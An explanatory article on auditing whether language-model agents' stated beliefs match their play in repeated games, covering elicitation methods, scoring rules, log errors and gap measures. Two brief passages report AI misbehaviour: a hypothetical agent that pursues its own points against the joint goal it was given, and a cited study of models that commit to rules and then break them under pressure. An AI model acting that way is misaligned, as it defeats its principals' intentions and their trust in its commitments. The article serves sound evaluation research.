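# Auditing an AI agent's self-reported beliefs against its behaviour in repeated games

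## What does such an audit compare, and why use repeated games?

A belief audit tests whether an AI agent's answers about a game match what happened in the game. The agent, usually a large language model (LLM), receives the rules in a prompt and replies with a move. It plays the same game against the same opponent for many rounds. Researchers ask it what it expects the opponent to do, or how it tends to play, and compare its answers with the log of moves. Economists first used this method on people. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024) asked players for their beliefs during a repeated game and found that those beliefs were generally accurate and explained the players' choice of strategies well.

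In an invented example, an agent plays 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. After the last round, a researcher asks the agent to describe the game, and it answers, "My opponent mostly cooperates, and so do I." According to the log, the opponent cooperated in 7 of the 20 rounds and the agent in 4. The agent has made two separate mistakes, one about its opponent and one about itself. The researcher can also ask whether defecting 16 times was sensible if the agent did believe that its opponent mostly cooperated.

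### Three comparisons

The case contains three different checks:

- **Accuracy** compares the agent's stated belief about the opponent with the opponent's play.
- **Self-knowledge** compares its stated belief about itself with its own play.
- **Consistency** compares its stated belief about the opponent with the action it chose.

Consistency measures whether an agent's action fits its stated belief about the opponent, even if that belief is false. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) counts an action as consistent if it is a best response to the stated belief, meaning that no other action has a higher expected payoff if the belief is true.

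In a second game, the stag hunt, the checks can give different results. Two players each choose to hunt stag or hare. If both hunt stag, each earns 4. A player who hunts stag alone earns 0, and a player who hunts hare earns 3 whatever the other does. Stag is therefore the better choice only if the other player is more than 75% likely to hunt stag. Suppose an opponent hunts stag in 18 of 20 rounds, regardless of what the agent does, and three agents hold the same stated beliefs throughout.

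| Agent | Stated belief about the opponent | Stated belief about itself | Own play | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stag in 90% of rounds | Stag in most rounds | Hare every round | Accuracy only |
| B | Stag in 30% of rounds | Stag every round | Stag every round | Self-knowledge only |
| C | Stag in 30% of rounds | Stag in most rounds | Hare every round | Consistency only |

Agent A should have hunted stag, which by its own estimate was worth 3.6 points a round, compared with 3 for hare. Agent B should have hunted hare, because a 30% chance that the other player joins in makes stag worth only 1.2. Yet B finished with 72 points and the other two agents with 60 each. So a good score is not evidence that an agent's beliefs are right or that it acts on them.

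Real models produce similar splits. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4, a model since superseded, play ten rounds of a coordination game with a partner that simply alternated between the two options. When asked to predict the partner's next move, GPT-4 got the pattern right from round 5 onward, but it kept choosing the option it preferred, so its predictions were accurate and its moves were inconsistent with them. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) reports a similar result from 1,080 games of Werewolf, where players must work out who holds a hidden role. The agents' beliefs carried usable information about the roles, but direct consistency between belief and action was low.

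The opposite pattern also occurs, in a weaker form. In the card and board games of *Instrumenting Failure* (2026), three models stated beliefs far from those that equilibrium play would justify. Still, when Qwen's actions responded to the state of the game at all, they agreed with its stated beliefs more often than chance would produce, by a margin of 0.19. Mistral's margin was 0.17, over only four test conditions, and OLMo had none.

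People do not always act on their stated beliefs, so perfect consistency would be an odd standard for a model. Subjects in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* played 14 one-shot games and failed to best respond to their own stated beliefs in almost half of them. In Rey-Biel's *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*, which used ten other one-shot games, 67.2% of actions were best responses, so the rate for people depends a good deal on the game.

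Much of the evidence on models' self-knowledge comes from personality questionnaires. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) covers 25 models and four traits, and finds that self-reports poorly predict what the models do in matching scenarios. The method may partly explain this result. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that existing studies give a model the questions and the tasks in separate sessions, whereas in a game both can refer to the same log.

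### The games and the standard opponents

Any game is a prisoner's dilemma if, in payoff, defecting alone beats mutual cooperation, which beats mutual defection, which beats cooperating alone. In a single round, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. A one-round game is therefore nearly useless for testing consistency, because an agent that always defects will pass no matter what it believes. Over many rounds, the relevant belief is about the rule the opponent follows, and different rules call for different play.

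Experimenters therefore write the opponent as a short program. The same few programs recur across the literature, and the agent's own play can also be compared with them. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) had models play against opponents that cooperated at random with a set probability, then compared the models' moves with those that a list of known strategies would have made. The list includes all six strategies in the table below, and its strategies cover more than 75% of the play in several earlier experiments with people.

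| Opponent | Rule | Agent's points over 20 rounds if it always cooperates | If it always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates every round | 60 | 100 |
| Always defect | Defects every round | 0 | 20 |
| Random | Cooperates with probability one half | 30 on average | 60 on average |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates first, then copies the agent's previous move | 60 | 24 |
| Grim trigger | Cooperates until the agent defects once, then defects for good | 60 | 24 |
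| Win-stay lose-shift | Repeats its last move if that earned 3 or 5, otherwise switches (here it opens with cooperation) | 60 | 60 |

As the table shows, the sixteen defections in the opening case make sense against an opponent that cooperates unconditionally, but they are a mistake against one that cooperates only in return, because they lower the agent's payoff. The belief "My opponent mostly cooperates" is too vague to distinguish between these two kinds of opponent.

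The table also shows why a false belief can be harmless. Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, ran a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, through 250 games of 30 rounds against every opponent in the table except win-stay lose-shift. Against the random player, the model identified its opponent correctly only 26% of the time, yet put an average probability of 0.87 on the best action. Defection is the best action against both a random player and a constant defector, so confusing the two doesn't lower the model's score. Mistaking tit-for-tat for a constant defector loses it many points, and the model often made this mistake once the log contained many mutual defections.

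Two more games allow for degrees of cooperation. In the trust game, one player receives some money and chooses how much of it to send to a partner. The experimenter triples that amount, and the partner chooses how much to return. In the public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to pay into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally. The group does best if everyone pays, but each member does best by paying nothing. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) used the trust game to check models' self-knowledge. They asked models to forecast how much they would send in the role of a given person, then had them play that role.

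### What repetition adds

The most basic reason to use repeated games is that they produce enough behaviour to measure. A single move cannot confirm or refute a claim that an opponent "mostly cooperates", but 20 moves can do so roughly. If an opponent cooperates with probability 0.7, the share of cooperative moves observed over 20 rounds has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and over 100 rounds it falls below 5. The same holds for an agent's claims about itself. Fontana and colleagues chose games of 100 rounds partly because, they argued, the few rounds common in earlier work had made it hard for models to detect an opponent's pattern.

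Repetition also gives the agent evidence that should change its beliefs. Suppose an agent starts out thinking it equally likely that its opponent always cooperates or plays at random. One cooperative move should raise the probability that the opponent always cooperates to two thirds, and five in a row should raise it to about 97%. A researcher can ask the agent for its belief after each round and check whether it moves in the right direction and by a reasonable amount. A one-shot game has no history, so it can only show what the agent assumed beforehand.

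Using a known program as the opponent also lets the experimenter check a stated belief against the program's actual rule, as well as against the moves it happened to produce. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) gives another reason to use fixed programs: every model faces the same opponent, so a difference between two models cannot come from opponents adapting differently. Strictly, only the rule is the same, because the opponent's moves can still depend on how each model plays. Tit-for-tat, for example, will keep cooperating with a model that cooperates but will defect after each defection by a model that doesn't.

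The auditor knows the opponent's rule, but the agent may have no way to work it out. Always cooperate, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift produce identical logs as long as both sides cooperate. Only a defection would distinguish them, and defecting against grim trigger ends cooperation for good. Models also see only the history that the experimenter includes in the prompt, which for Das and Dube was the ten most recent rounds. They caution that assigning a low probability to the true opponent is therefore not always an error of inference. To be fair, an auditor should compare the agent's reported beliefs with what it could have concluded from the log it was shown.

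### Why this is an interpretability question

Interpretability is the study of what produces a model's outputs. It covers a stated belief when someone uses that belief to explain the model's behaviour. For example, "I defected because I expected my opponent to defect" is a claim about what caused the defection, and it may be untrue even if the expectation was accurate. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. A decision maker can sincerely hold inaccurate beliefs and act on them, while an LLM can output a probability that has no connection with any decision it makes. They argue that a reported belief explains the model's choices only if it captures all the information about the unknown that those choices reveal, and if the choices change when the belief changes.

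Games let researchers test an agent's claims about its beliefs because they know the payoffs and can work out what a given belief implies. In *TriEx*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this with poker. They record the agent's explanation before it acts and separately store its profile of each opponent. An outside auditor then compares both with the action and with quantities computed from the game, such as pot odds. Explanations were mostly faithful in the opening stage of a hand. Later, as decisions became more complex, more explanations contradicted the action or the state of the game, or left out beliefs that mattered to the decision.

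Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement. In a game with two actions, an agent choosing at random will often match its stated belief. *Instrumenting Failure* reports a chance match rate of 50% in Kuhn poker and 12% in Liar's Dice. Even when the match rate is well above chance, the belief may not have caused the action, because something else may have produced both. This is one reason some researchers also look for beliefs inside the network.

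### A belief-behaviour gap is not goal misalignment

In AI safety, "misalignment" usually means goal misalignment, where an agent pursues ends that its developers or users did not intend. A mismatch between stated beliefs and behaviour is a separate problem, and either can occur without the other. An agent told to maximise its own points may do so and still miscount how often it cooperated. An agent told to maximise the joint score might defect for its own benefit in 18 of 20 rounds and correctly report that it defects 90% of the time. The second agent would pass the self-knowledge check while pursuing the wrong goal.

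### Do language models have beliefs at all?

Researchers disagree about whether LLMs have beliefs. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, ties the idea of belief to behaviour and points out that, strictly speaking, an LLM is only a function from a sequence of text to probabilities for what comes next. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it plausible that models have degrees of confidence but find the evidence inconclusive, and they warn that current measurements could be wrong even if such states exist. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets four criteria for counting an internal representation as a belief and allows that a model may have no representation that meets them. Wilder takes a more permissive view, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system has beliefs if treating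 it as a roughly rational believer predicts its behaviour well. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this by giving models 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each of 500 cases in three domains. For the most capable models, a single number inferred from some of the answers predicted the others well, but it was much less reliable for weaker models. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all of this and still deny that the models believe anything. Their tasks were single decisions, so the result may not carry over to repeated games.

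In game theory, a belief is a probability distribution over something the player cannot observe, such as the opponent's strategy. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) uses the word in this sense and expressly sets aside its meaning in the study of minds. A stated belief is then the agent's answer to a question about the game. That answer can be right or wrong whether or not the agent has a mind, so an audit does not need to settle whether it does.

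## How are the stated belief and the actual behaviour measured?

The auditor has to ask the agent for its belief and infer from its log of moves what kind of player it is. A poor method for either step can produce a false gap between belief and behaviour or hide a real one.

### What to ask

The most exact question to ask the agent is how likely its opponent is to cooperate in the next round. If the agent answers 70%, the auditor can compare that figure with the probability in the opponent's program, or with the opponent's share of cooperative moves over many rounds. In the experiments with people in *M Equilibrium* (2018), subjects answered this question in percentage chances on the same screen where they made their choice.

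A forecast for one round reveals little about the rule behind the move. After a round in which both players cooperated, a 100% chance of cooperation is the right forecast for both tit-for-tat and an unconditional cooperator. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026), each human subject instead estimated how many times out of 100 the other participant would choose each of ten plans for the whole match.

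Questions about named strategies and traits are easier to ask but harder to score. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments between copies of small open models. After every match they asked the model whether its opponent mostly followed tit-for-tat, and whether it was forgiving, meaning inclined to cooperate again after a defection against it. Because the opponents were also language models, they had no coded strategy to check the answers against. Whoever scores the answers has to decide how closely a player must follow tit-for-tat to count as "mostly" following it.

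| Format | Example answer | What the auditor can check it against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the next move | "70% cooperate" | The program's probability, or the share of such moves over many rounds | Covers one round, not the rule |
| Probabilities over strategies | "60% tit-for-tat, 40% always cooperate" | The program, or what the evidence supported | The true strategy must be on the list |
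| Trait rating | "Forgiveness: 4 out of 5" | A rate in the log that the auditor tied to the trait beforehand | The scale has no natural unit |
| Named strategy | "Tit-for-tat" | The program, or the moves that strategy would have made | Gives no degree of confidence |
| Free text | "It punishes me but comes back" | Whatever a reader can code from it | Coding adds its own errors |

Free text can hold the most detail, as in the opponent profiles of Wang and colleagues' poker agents. A researcher can get a plain probability from a language model either by asking for a decimal number or by asking for a single digit that stands for the predicted move and reading the probability the network gives to each digit. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) uses both methods and treats them as different measurements.

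### When to ask, and in which context

If the auditor asks the agent for its belief before a move, the answer may influence that move, and if the auditor asks afterwards, the agent may state a belief that justifies what it has already done. Once the agent has seen the result of the round, its answer includes new evidence and should be compared with its next move. An answer given at the end of the game is a summary, which the auditor should compare with the whole game because it can't show what the agent expected in a particular round.

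Researchers can't avoid these trade-offs with people, but they can avoid some of them with a language model, because its only information about the game is the text in its prompt. They can copy the history up to round 5, ask the question in the copy, and continue the real game from the original, which doesn't contain the question. Tonini and Galke did a simple version of this by keeping their questions out of the prompts used for play.

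If the model reasoned at length before it moved and the copy doesn't include that reasoning, the copy has to form a new belief, which may differ from the one behind the move. The role assigned in the prompt may also affect the model's predictions. As a player, GPT-4 needed until round 5 to predict its alternating partner, but it predicted the same pattern from round 3 when Akata and colleagues showed it a game between two outside players. Two rounds is a small difference in a ten-round game.

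### Paying for accuracy

Economists usually pay subjects for accurate beliefs, to give them a reason to think about the question and answer honestly. The payment formula is called a scoring rule. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) defines a scoring rule as proper if a person gets the highest expected payoff by reporting the belief they really hold.

The quadratic scoring rule is the standard example. In the version used in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (2021), a person who assigns probability *a* to a statement earns 100(1 − (1 − *a*)²) points if the statement is true and 100(1 − *a*²) points if it is false. A player who thinks the opponent is 70% likely to cooperate, and reports that belief truthfully, would earn 91 points if the opponent cooperates and 51 if not.

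| Stated probability | Points if the opponent cooperates | Points if it defects | Expected points at a true belief of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 70% | 91 | 51 | 79 |
| 90% | 99 | 19 | 75 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 70 |

If a player believes the other will cooperate with probability *p* but reports *a*, the expected score is 100(1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*a* − *p*)²). The player controls only the last term, which is smallest when *a* equals *p*, so an honest report earns the highest expected score. A simpler rule that gave 100*a* points for cooperation and 100(1 − *a*) for defection would reward exaggeration. Under that rule, a player whose true belief is 0.7 would expect 58 points from reporting it honestly and 70 from claiming to be certain of cooperation.

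Scoring rules that look reasonable can also reward different answers. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, describe a game in which one player predicts how confident another will be, on a scale of 0 to 100. The game awarded a point for any prediction within 10 of the true figure, while the analysis graded predictions by a quadratic rule. Suppose the other player reports 90 in six games out of ten and 30 in the other four. The quadratic rule favours the average, 66, which never earns a point in the game, while a prediction of 90 earns one 60% of the time. An auditor who announces one rule but grades answers by another may mistake a sensible answer for a false belief.

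Experiments with people need further precautions. The quadratic rule is designed for subjects who care only about expected points, but a cautious person may report a belief closer to 50% than their real one to avoid a bad score. The binarized scoring rule addresses this by converting points into the chance of winning a fixed prize. *S Equilibrium* (2023) applied it in every round and paid each subject for either the game or the belief, chosen at random. If subjects were paid for both, a player could choose an action that pays off if the opponent cooperates, then insure against a loss by reporting that the opponent will probably defect.

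Payment can still distort the choice itself. In *Nondistortionary belief elicitation*, Pęski and Stewart (2025) give the example of a test-taker who earns more by being confident and right. If unsure of the correct answer, the test-taker might pick an obviously wrong one and report near certainty that it is wrong. A player in a repeated game can similarly make the opponent easier to predict, for example by defecting against grim trigger, which then defects in every later round. For questions about a subject's own choice, Pęski and Stewart show that asking what payoff the subject expects is often safer than asking how likely the choice is to be the best one.

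None of this has a clear counterpart for a language model. A model receives no money, and a promise of points for accuracy is only more text in the prompt. It might change the answers, but the proof that honest reporting maximises the expected reward assumes someone who is trying to maximise it, and an auditor can't assume that of a model. Developers could make the reward real by rewarding accurate forecasts during training. Xie and colleagues did something close to this when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on its opponents' true move probabilities, and its forecasts improved when it also had information about what kind of opponent it faced. But training produces a different model from the one whose beliefs the auditor set out to measure.

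In an audit of a model, a scoring rule grades the answers without giving the model any reason to make them accurate. Unpaid questions can still be useful, and Pęski and Stewart cite several studies that use them to measure people's uncertainty about their own decisions. But an auditor has less reason to treat a model's first answer as its best estimate, and should check whether the answer stays the same when the question is reworded.

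### Does asking change the play?

Pęski and Stewart describe an experiment by Rutström and Wilcox that compared paid and unpaid belief questions in a repeated game. Paying people to state their beliefs changed how they played, possibly because it made them think differently about the game rather than because they wanted the extra money.

Asking a language model for its belief can affect its behaviour more directly, because whatever the model has already written becomes part of the input for the next word. Akata and colleagues gave an early demonstration in 2023. When they had GPT-4 predict its alternating partner's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate too, from round 6. This was useful for developers, but for an auditor it means that the question changed the behaviour under study.

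Xie and colleagues show that the change can go in either direction. Their game is hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The seeker earns 1 point for choosing the same place as the hider and loses 1 otherwise, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse. Each condition has 20 matches of 50 rounds. In the action-only version, the model gives only its move. In the structured version, it first names the opponent's strategy, predicts the opponent's next move and states its own best reply.

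| Model | Opponent | Role | Change in points per match with structured output | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Learning program | Hider | +9.0 | 3.9 to 14.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | Learning program | Seeker | +1.7 | −1.2 to 4.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Learning program | Hider | −1.0 | −6.9 to 5.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Learning program | Seeker | +2.1 | −1.0 to 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Win-stay lose-shift | Hider | −31.9 | −34.0 to −29.6 |
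| Qwen2.5-32B | Win-stay lose-shift | Seeker | −26.8 | −30.4 to −22.9 |

The learning program models how its opponent learns. Turning one lost round into a win is worth 2 points, so GPT-5.4 won between four and five more rounds per match as hider. Against an opponent that follows a simple fixed rule, Qwen2.5-32B won about 16 fewer rounds as hider and 13 fewer as seeker.

The GPT-5.4 result is more trustworthy than the Qwen2.5-32B result because Xie and colleagues ran both versions afresh, with the same descriptions of possible strategies in each prompt. For Qwen2.5-32B, they compared new or archived runs that also differed in prompt, software and length limits. One of the structured prompts for hiders asked for the opponent's next "hiding action", although the model was the hider. That may account for some of the 31.9 points, but it can't explain the loss as seeker. Neither comparison isolates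 the effect of the belief question, because the structured version also asks for a strategy and a best reply.

Across other sizes of Qwen2.5, the effect of asking questions varied with the opponent and the role. The 7B model did worse as seeker against all six opponents, by 0.8 to 23.2 points, while the 14B model as hider ranged from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 21.7. An auditor therefore can't measure the effect once and subtract it everywhere. It is safer to include some games without questions, played by the same model against the same opponent, to check whether the questions changed the play.

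A belief written down just before a move doesn't necessarily cause the move. In a separate check on an untrained Qwen2.5-7B, Xie and colleagues compared the model's stated best reply with its own prediction of the opponent's move. A hider should choose the place it doesn't expect the opponent to choose, and a seeker should choose the place it does. The model's reply was consistent with its prediction in 959 of 1,000 decisions as hider but only 394 of 1,000 as seeker, so in both roles it mostly named the place it had not predicted. If it had been tested only as hider, it would have seemed to reason from its predictions.

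### Turning the log into a measure of behaviour

The simplest measure of behaviour is the overall cooperation rate, the number of cooperative moves divided by the number of rounds. It can test a claim such as "I cooperate most of the time" but not a claim about how a player treats strangers. Tonini and Galke measure that by counting first rounds separately. When teams competed, the model Phi-4 cooperated in 29% of first rounds but in only 13% of all rounds.

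An overall cooperation rate also depends on the other player. In the prisoner's dilemma run by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 never cooperated again with an opponent that defected once and then cooperated for the rest of the game. When they told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again in round 3. A cooperation rate from either game describes GPT-4's behaviour in that game rather than a fixed trait.

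Rates conditional on the last round separate a player's rule from its circumstances. Against a random opponent, a tit-for-tat player cooperates about half the time, and so does a player that flips a coin. But tit-for-tat always cooperates after the opponent has cooperated and never after it has defected, whereas the coin-flipper cooperates half the time in both cases. Splitting the log by both players' last moves gives a fuller profile:

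| Strategy | Both cooperated | Only the other player defected | Only this player defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |

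Measuring each situation separately leaves little data for each one. If twenty rounds are spread evenly over four situations, each situation gets about five, and a rate of one half estimated from five moves has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. Usually the rounds aren't spread evenly, and some situations never occur.

Researchers can also match the whole sequence of moves to a named strategy. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, generated artificial games using four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. They trained classifiers to recognise the strategy from the moves. The best classifier identified about 94% of the artificial players correctly even with 5% of moves altered at random, and they applied it to language models' ten-round games.

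That accuracy doesn't apply to the language models, which may follow none of the four strategies. Grim trigger isn't one of the four, so the classifier must either mislabel a player that follows it or give an uncertain result. Huynh and colleagues kept only games in which the classifier gave one strategy a probability above 0.9. This removes ambiguous games, but also those in which a model did something new. They also found that a short game often fits several strategies, and they counted such a game under each one. Their figure of 34.1% win-stay lose-shift for GPT-4o can therefore include games that also fit other strategies.

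Using an opponent program with known move probabilities avoids most of these difficulties. Suppose the program cooperates with probability 0.7, the agent forecasts a 70% chance of cooperation, and the program happens to defect. The forecast is exactly right, even though it would score poorly against that one move. Xie and colleagues use opponents whose software gives the probability of each move before it happens, so they can grade each forecast without averaging over many moves.

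No such program exists for the agent's own behaviour. With a language model, unlike with a person, the auditor can instead restore the same history and have the model choose again a hundred times. If it cooperates in 62 of those runs, its chance of cooperating at that point is roughly 62%. Resampling is the fairest test of a claim about what the agent would probably do next, while a claim about what it did should be checked against the log.

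### When different players leave the same log

Researchers call two strategies observationally equivalent when the available record doesn't distinguish them. For example, an unconditional cooperator and a grim-trigger player look the same if their opponents have never defected, however many rounds of mutual cooperation are recorded.

The difference between these two opponents can still matter a great deal. Suppose both players have cooperated for the first ten rounds of the 20-round prisoner's dilemma. If the agent keeps cooperating, it earns 30 points in the second half against either opponent. If it defects from round 11 on, it earns 50 against the unconditional cooperator but only 14 against grim trigger: 5 in the first round of defection and 1 in each of the other nine. If the agent says "It would forgive me", the auditor can't confirm or refute the claim from the log. The auditor can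 score it against the opponent's program, but shouldn't call it a misreading of the evidence.

The auditor can avoid this problem by asking only questions that can be answered from the log, such as how often the opponent has cooperated so far. Alternatively, the experimenter can make the strategies diverge by adding occasional random moves or by starting the agent from a prepared history that contains a defection. Both random moves and a prepared history show the agent evidence that it might never have produced through its own play.

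Xie and colleagues point out that in the hide-and-seek game, every forecast on the same side of 50% leads to the same move. A seeker that gives the left-hand place a probability of 0.51 plays just like one that gives it 0.99, so good play can't show that a forecast is accurate. An accurate forecast for one round also can't show that the agent has understood its opponent. Xie and colleagues constructed internal states of an opponent that produced the same probability but changed differently after the next move.

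### What the agent could have known

To distinguish bad luck from bad reasoning, the auditor needs a reference posterior, the belief an ideal Bayesian reasoner would reach from the same log.

Suppose the agent knows that its opponent is one of two programs. One cooperates with probability 0.8 in every round and the other with probability 0.4, and at the start each is equally likely. The agent then sees 4 cooperations in 6 rounds. For any particular order of these moves, the calculation is:

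- Probability of the moves under the first program: 0.8⁴ × 0.2² = 0.016384
- Probability under the second program: 0.4⁴ × 0.6² = 0.009216
- Posterior for the first program: 0.016384 / (0.016384 + 0.009216) = 0.64

The calculation is quicker with odds. Each cooperation doubles the odds in favour of the first program, because 0.8 is twice 0.4, and each defection divides them by three, because 0.2 is a third of 0.6. Starting from even odds, four cooperations and two defections give odds of 16 to 9, or a probability of 0.64.

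If the opponent was in fact the second program, an agent that says "64% likely to be the first" favours the wrong program even though it has reasoned perfectly. The second program cooperates at least 4 times in 6 rounds in about 18% of games, and in all of those games an ideal reasoner would favour the wrong program. If the opponent was the first program, an agent that says 95% is closer to the truth than the ideal reasoner, but it has still overreacted to six rounds of evidence.

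The wording of the question also matters here. If the researcher asks for the chance that the opponent will cooperate next, the right answer is the average of the two programs' cooperation rates, weighted by the posterior. That is 0.64 × 0.8 + 0.36 × 0.4, or about 0.66, not the first program's posterior probability of 0.64. If the opponent is the second program, the true chance is 0.4.

This reference depends on the agent knowing the two candidates and their starting odds. If the agent knows only that it faces "another player", many starting beliefs are defensible, and each leads to a different posterior. The auditor can then either state the candidates in the prompt or report how much the conclusion depends on the assumed starting belief. Xie and colleagues used a third method in part of their study, training a separate predictor on games like those shown to GPT-5.4. The predictor forecast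 better than GPT-5.4 from the same observations, so the evidence supported better forecasts. But the predictor had practised on this particular game, so the comparison doesn't show what a newcomer should have concluded.

### Faults in the record

The measurements described so far assume that the log is accurate. Pechon-Elkins and Chun show the risk of this assumption in an audit of their own benchmark, a collection of 1,855 games among seven language models. They checked the first release, from March 2026, against the models' raw replies and withdrew several of its findings.

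The most damaging fault was a limit of 1,024 tokens, or word fragments, per reply. Models that reason at length before answering often used up the limit and returned nothing. The software that read the replies then filled in a default move and stored it as if the model had chosen it. In the prisoner's dilemma the default was to defect, and it accounted for 1,498 of the 1,920 moves recorded for Kimi K2. The first release had credited Kimi K2 with "strategic defection timing". If an auditor had asked Kimi K2 how often it defects, even an accurate answer would have looked like a large underestimate.

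The same fault also affects beliefs about opponents. A model that faced Kimi K2 and called it a habitual defector would have correctly described the moves it saw, but not how Kimi K2 plays when it answers. Once Pechon-Elkins and Chun excluded the defaults, average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through all 15 rounds, whereas in the original record it fell to 76%.

Their second fault was an incorrect target for how often the models should bluff. In the bluffing game, each player receives a number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one, and the other player can challenge the claim. In the first release, the target was an equilibrium bluffing rate of 0.340, calculated from payoffs that differed from those in the actual game. An exact solution of the actual game gives a rate of two thirds among players holding 3 or less, and one third among all players.

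By rounds 9 and 10, the recorded bluff rate among players with low numbers had drifted to 0.344, and the first release wrongly reported that the models had converged on the equilibrium. The defaults had pulled the rate down, because the default claim was 1, which is never a bluff. Among genuine replies, the rate varied between 0.48 and 0.64 and did not settle on any of the reference values. The close agreement between theory and data came from two unrelated mistakes, so the log needs checking even when results match a prediction.

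The benchmark also judged cooperation by a theory for games in which everyone knows which round is last, but the models saw only the current round's number, not the total. An auditor has to read the prompt as it was sent, not as the paper describes it, because what counts as a sensible belief or move depends on what the prompt told the agent.

A third error was in the analysis code. To test whether wording mattered, Pechon-Elkins and Chun had two models play the bluffing game under three descriptions of the same rules. The first release wrongly reported that bluffing vanished under both new descriptions, because the logs for those versions lacked a field that the code needed and the code returned a rate of zero instead of no result. After the correction, Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed at almost the same rate under all three descriptions, between 0.58 and 0.59. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 0.08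 under the original wording to 0.67 and 0.65 under the new ones.

Researchers can misinterpret even a correctly recorded move if the model misunderstood the game. Huynh and colleagues suspect that Claude 3.5 Haiku, playing in Vietnamese with very small stakes, tried to maximise its penalties instead of minimising them. A log would list such moves as defections, although the model may not have intended to defect. Asking the model to work out a few payoffs before the game would catch many such misunderstandings.

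Researchers can fix the other faults by keeping every raw reply and marking each move as valid only if it matches what the model wrote. Pechon-Elkins and Chun now publish these marks with their data. Handling the invalid rounds is harder. Filling them with a default move records behaviour the model never showed, but if a model fails to answer in difficult rounds, dropping those rounds makes it look better than it is. In their main tests of forecasts, Xie and colleagues counted a missing answer as the largest possible error and also reported the error on valid answers alone. In live games they replaced each unreadable move with a random one and reported how often they did so, which was 1,184 of 12,000 decisions for the smallest Qwen2.5 model.

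## How is the gap between them turned into a number?

Suppose an agent plays 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Its opponent cooperates in 12 rounds, a rate of 0.60, but the agent estimates 0.75. The agent itself cooperates in 8 rounds, a rate of 0.40, but estimates 0.70. An auditor can express these two overestimates in several ways, each of which omits some information.

### Match or no match

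The simplest measure turns each figure into a yes or no answer to whether the player mostly cooperates. If "mostly" means more than half the time, the agent is right about its opponent, because 0.75 and 0.60 are both above 0.5. It is wrong about itself, because 0.70 is above 0.5 and 0.40 is below. The results are easy to report as a share of correct answers, but this measure ignores the size of each error. An agent that puts its opponent's cooperation rate at 0.95 when it is 0.55 is marked right despite an error of 0.40, while an agent that says 0.51 when the rate is 0.49 is marked wrong for an error of 0.02.

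A threshold can also make the gap depend on behaviour alone. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) measures a "Say-Do gap", the share of runs in which an agent commits strongly to following its rules and then breaks them under pressure. A judge scored each commitment from 1 to 5, and 4 or more counted as strong. Every model scored at least 4 in every run, so the reported gaps, from 2.9% to 6.2% across three models, were just the rates at which the models broke the rules.

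Two studies of models' professed values use both a threshold measure and a continuous one. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) reduces each answer to "agree" or "disagree" and reports an "Alignment Rate", which measures how well statements and actions match. Because reducing the answers loses information, the paper adds an "Alignment Distance" based on the absolute differences between the original answers. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) keeps both measures but allows a neutral category and rescales the distance.

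### Direction and size

The signed error is the stated value minus the actual value. It is +0.15 for the agent's belief about its opponent and +0.30 for its belief about itself. The alignment score is 1 minus the absolute error (the error without its sign), which gives 0.85 for the belief about the opponent and 0.70 for the belief about itself. "Alignment" here means only that the report is close to the behaviour.

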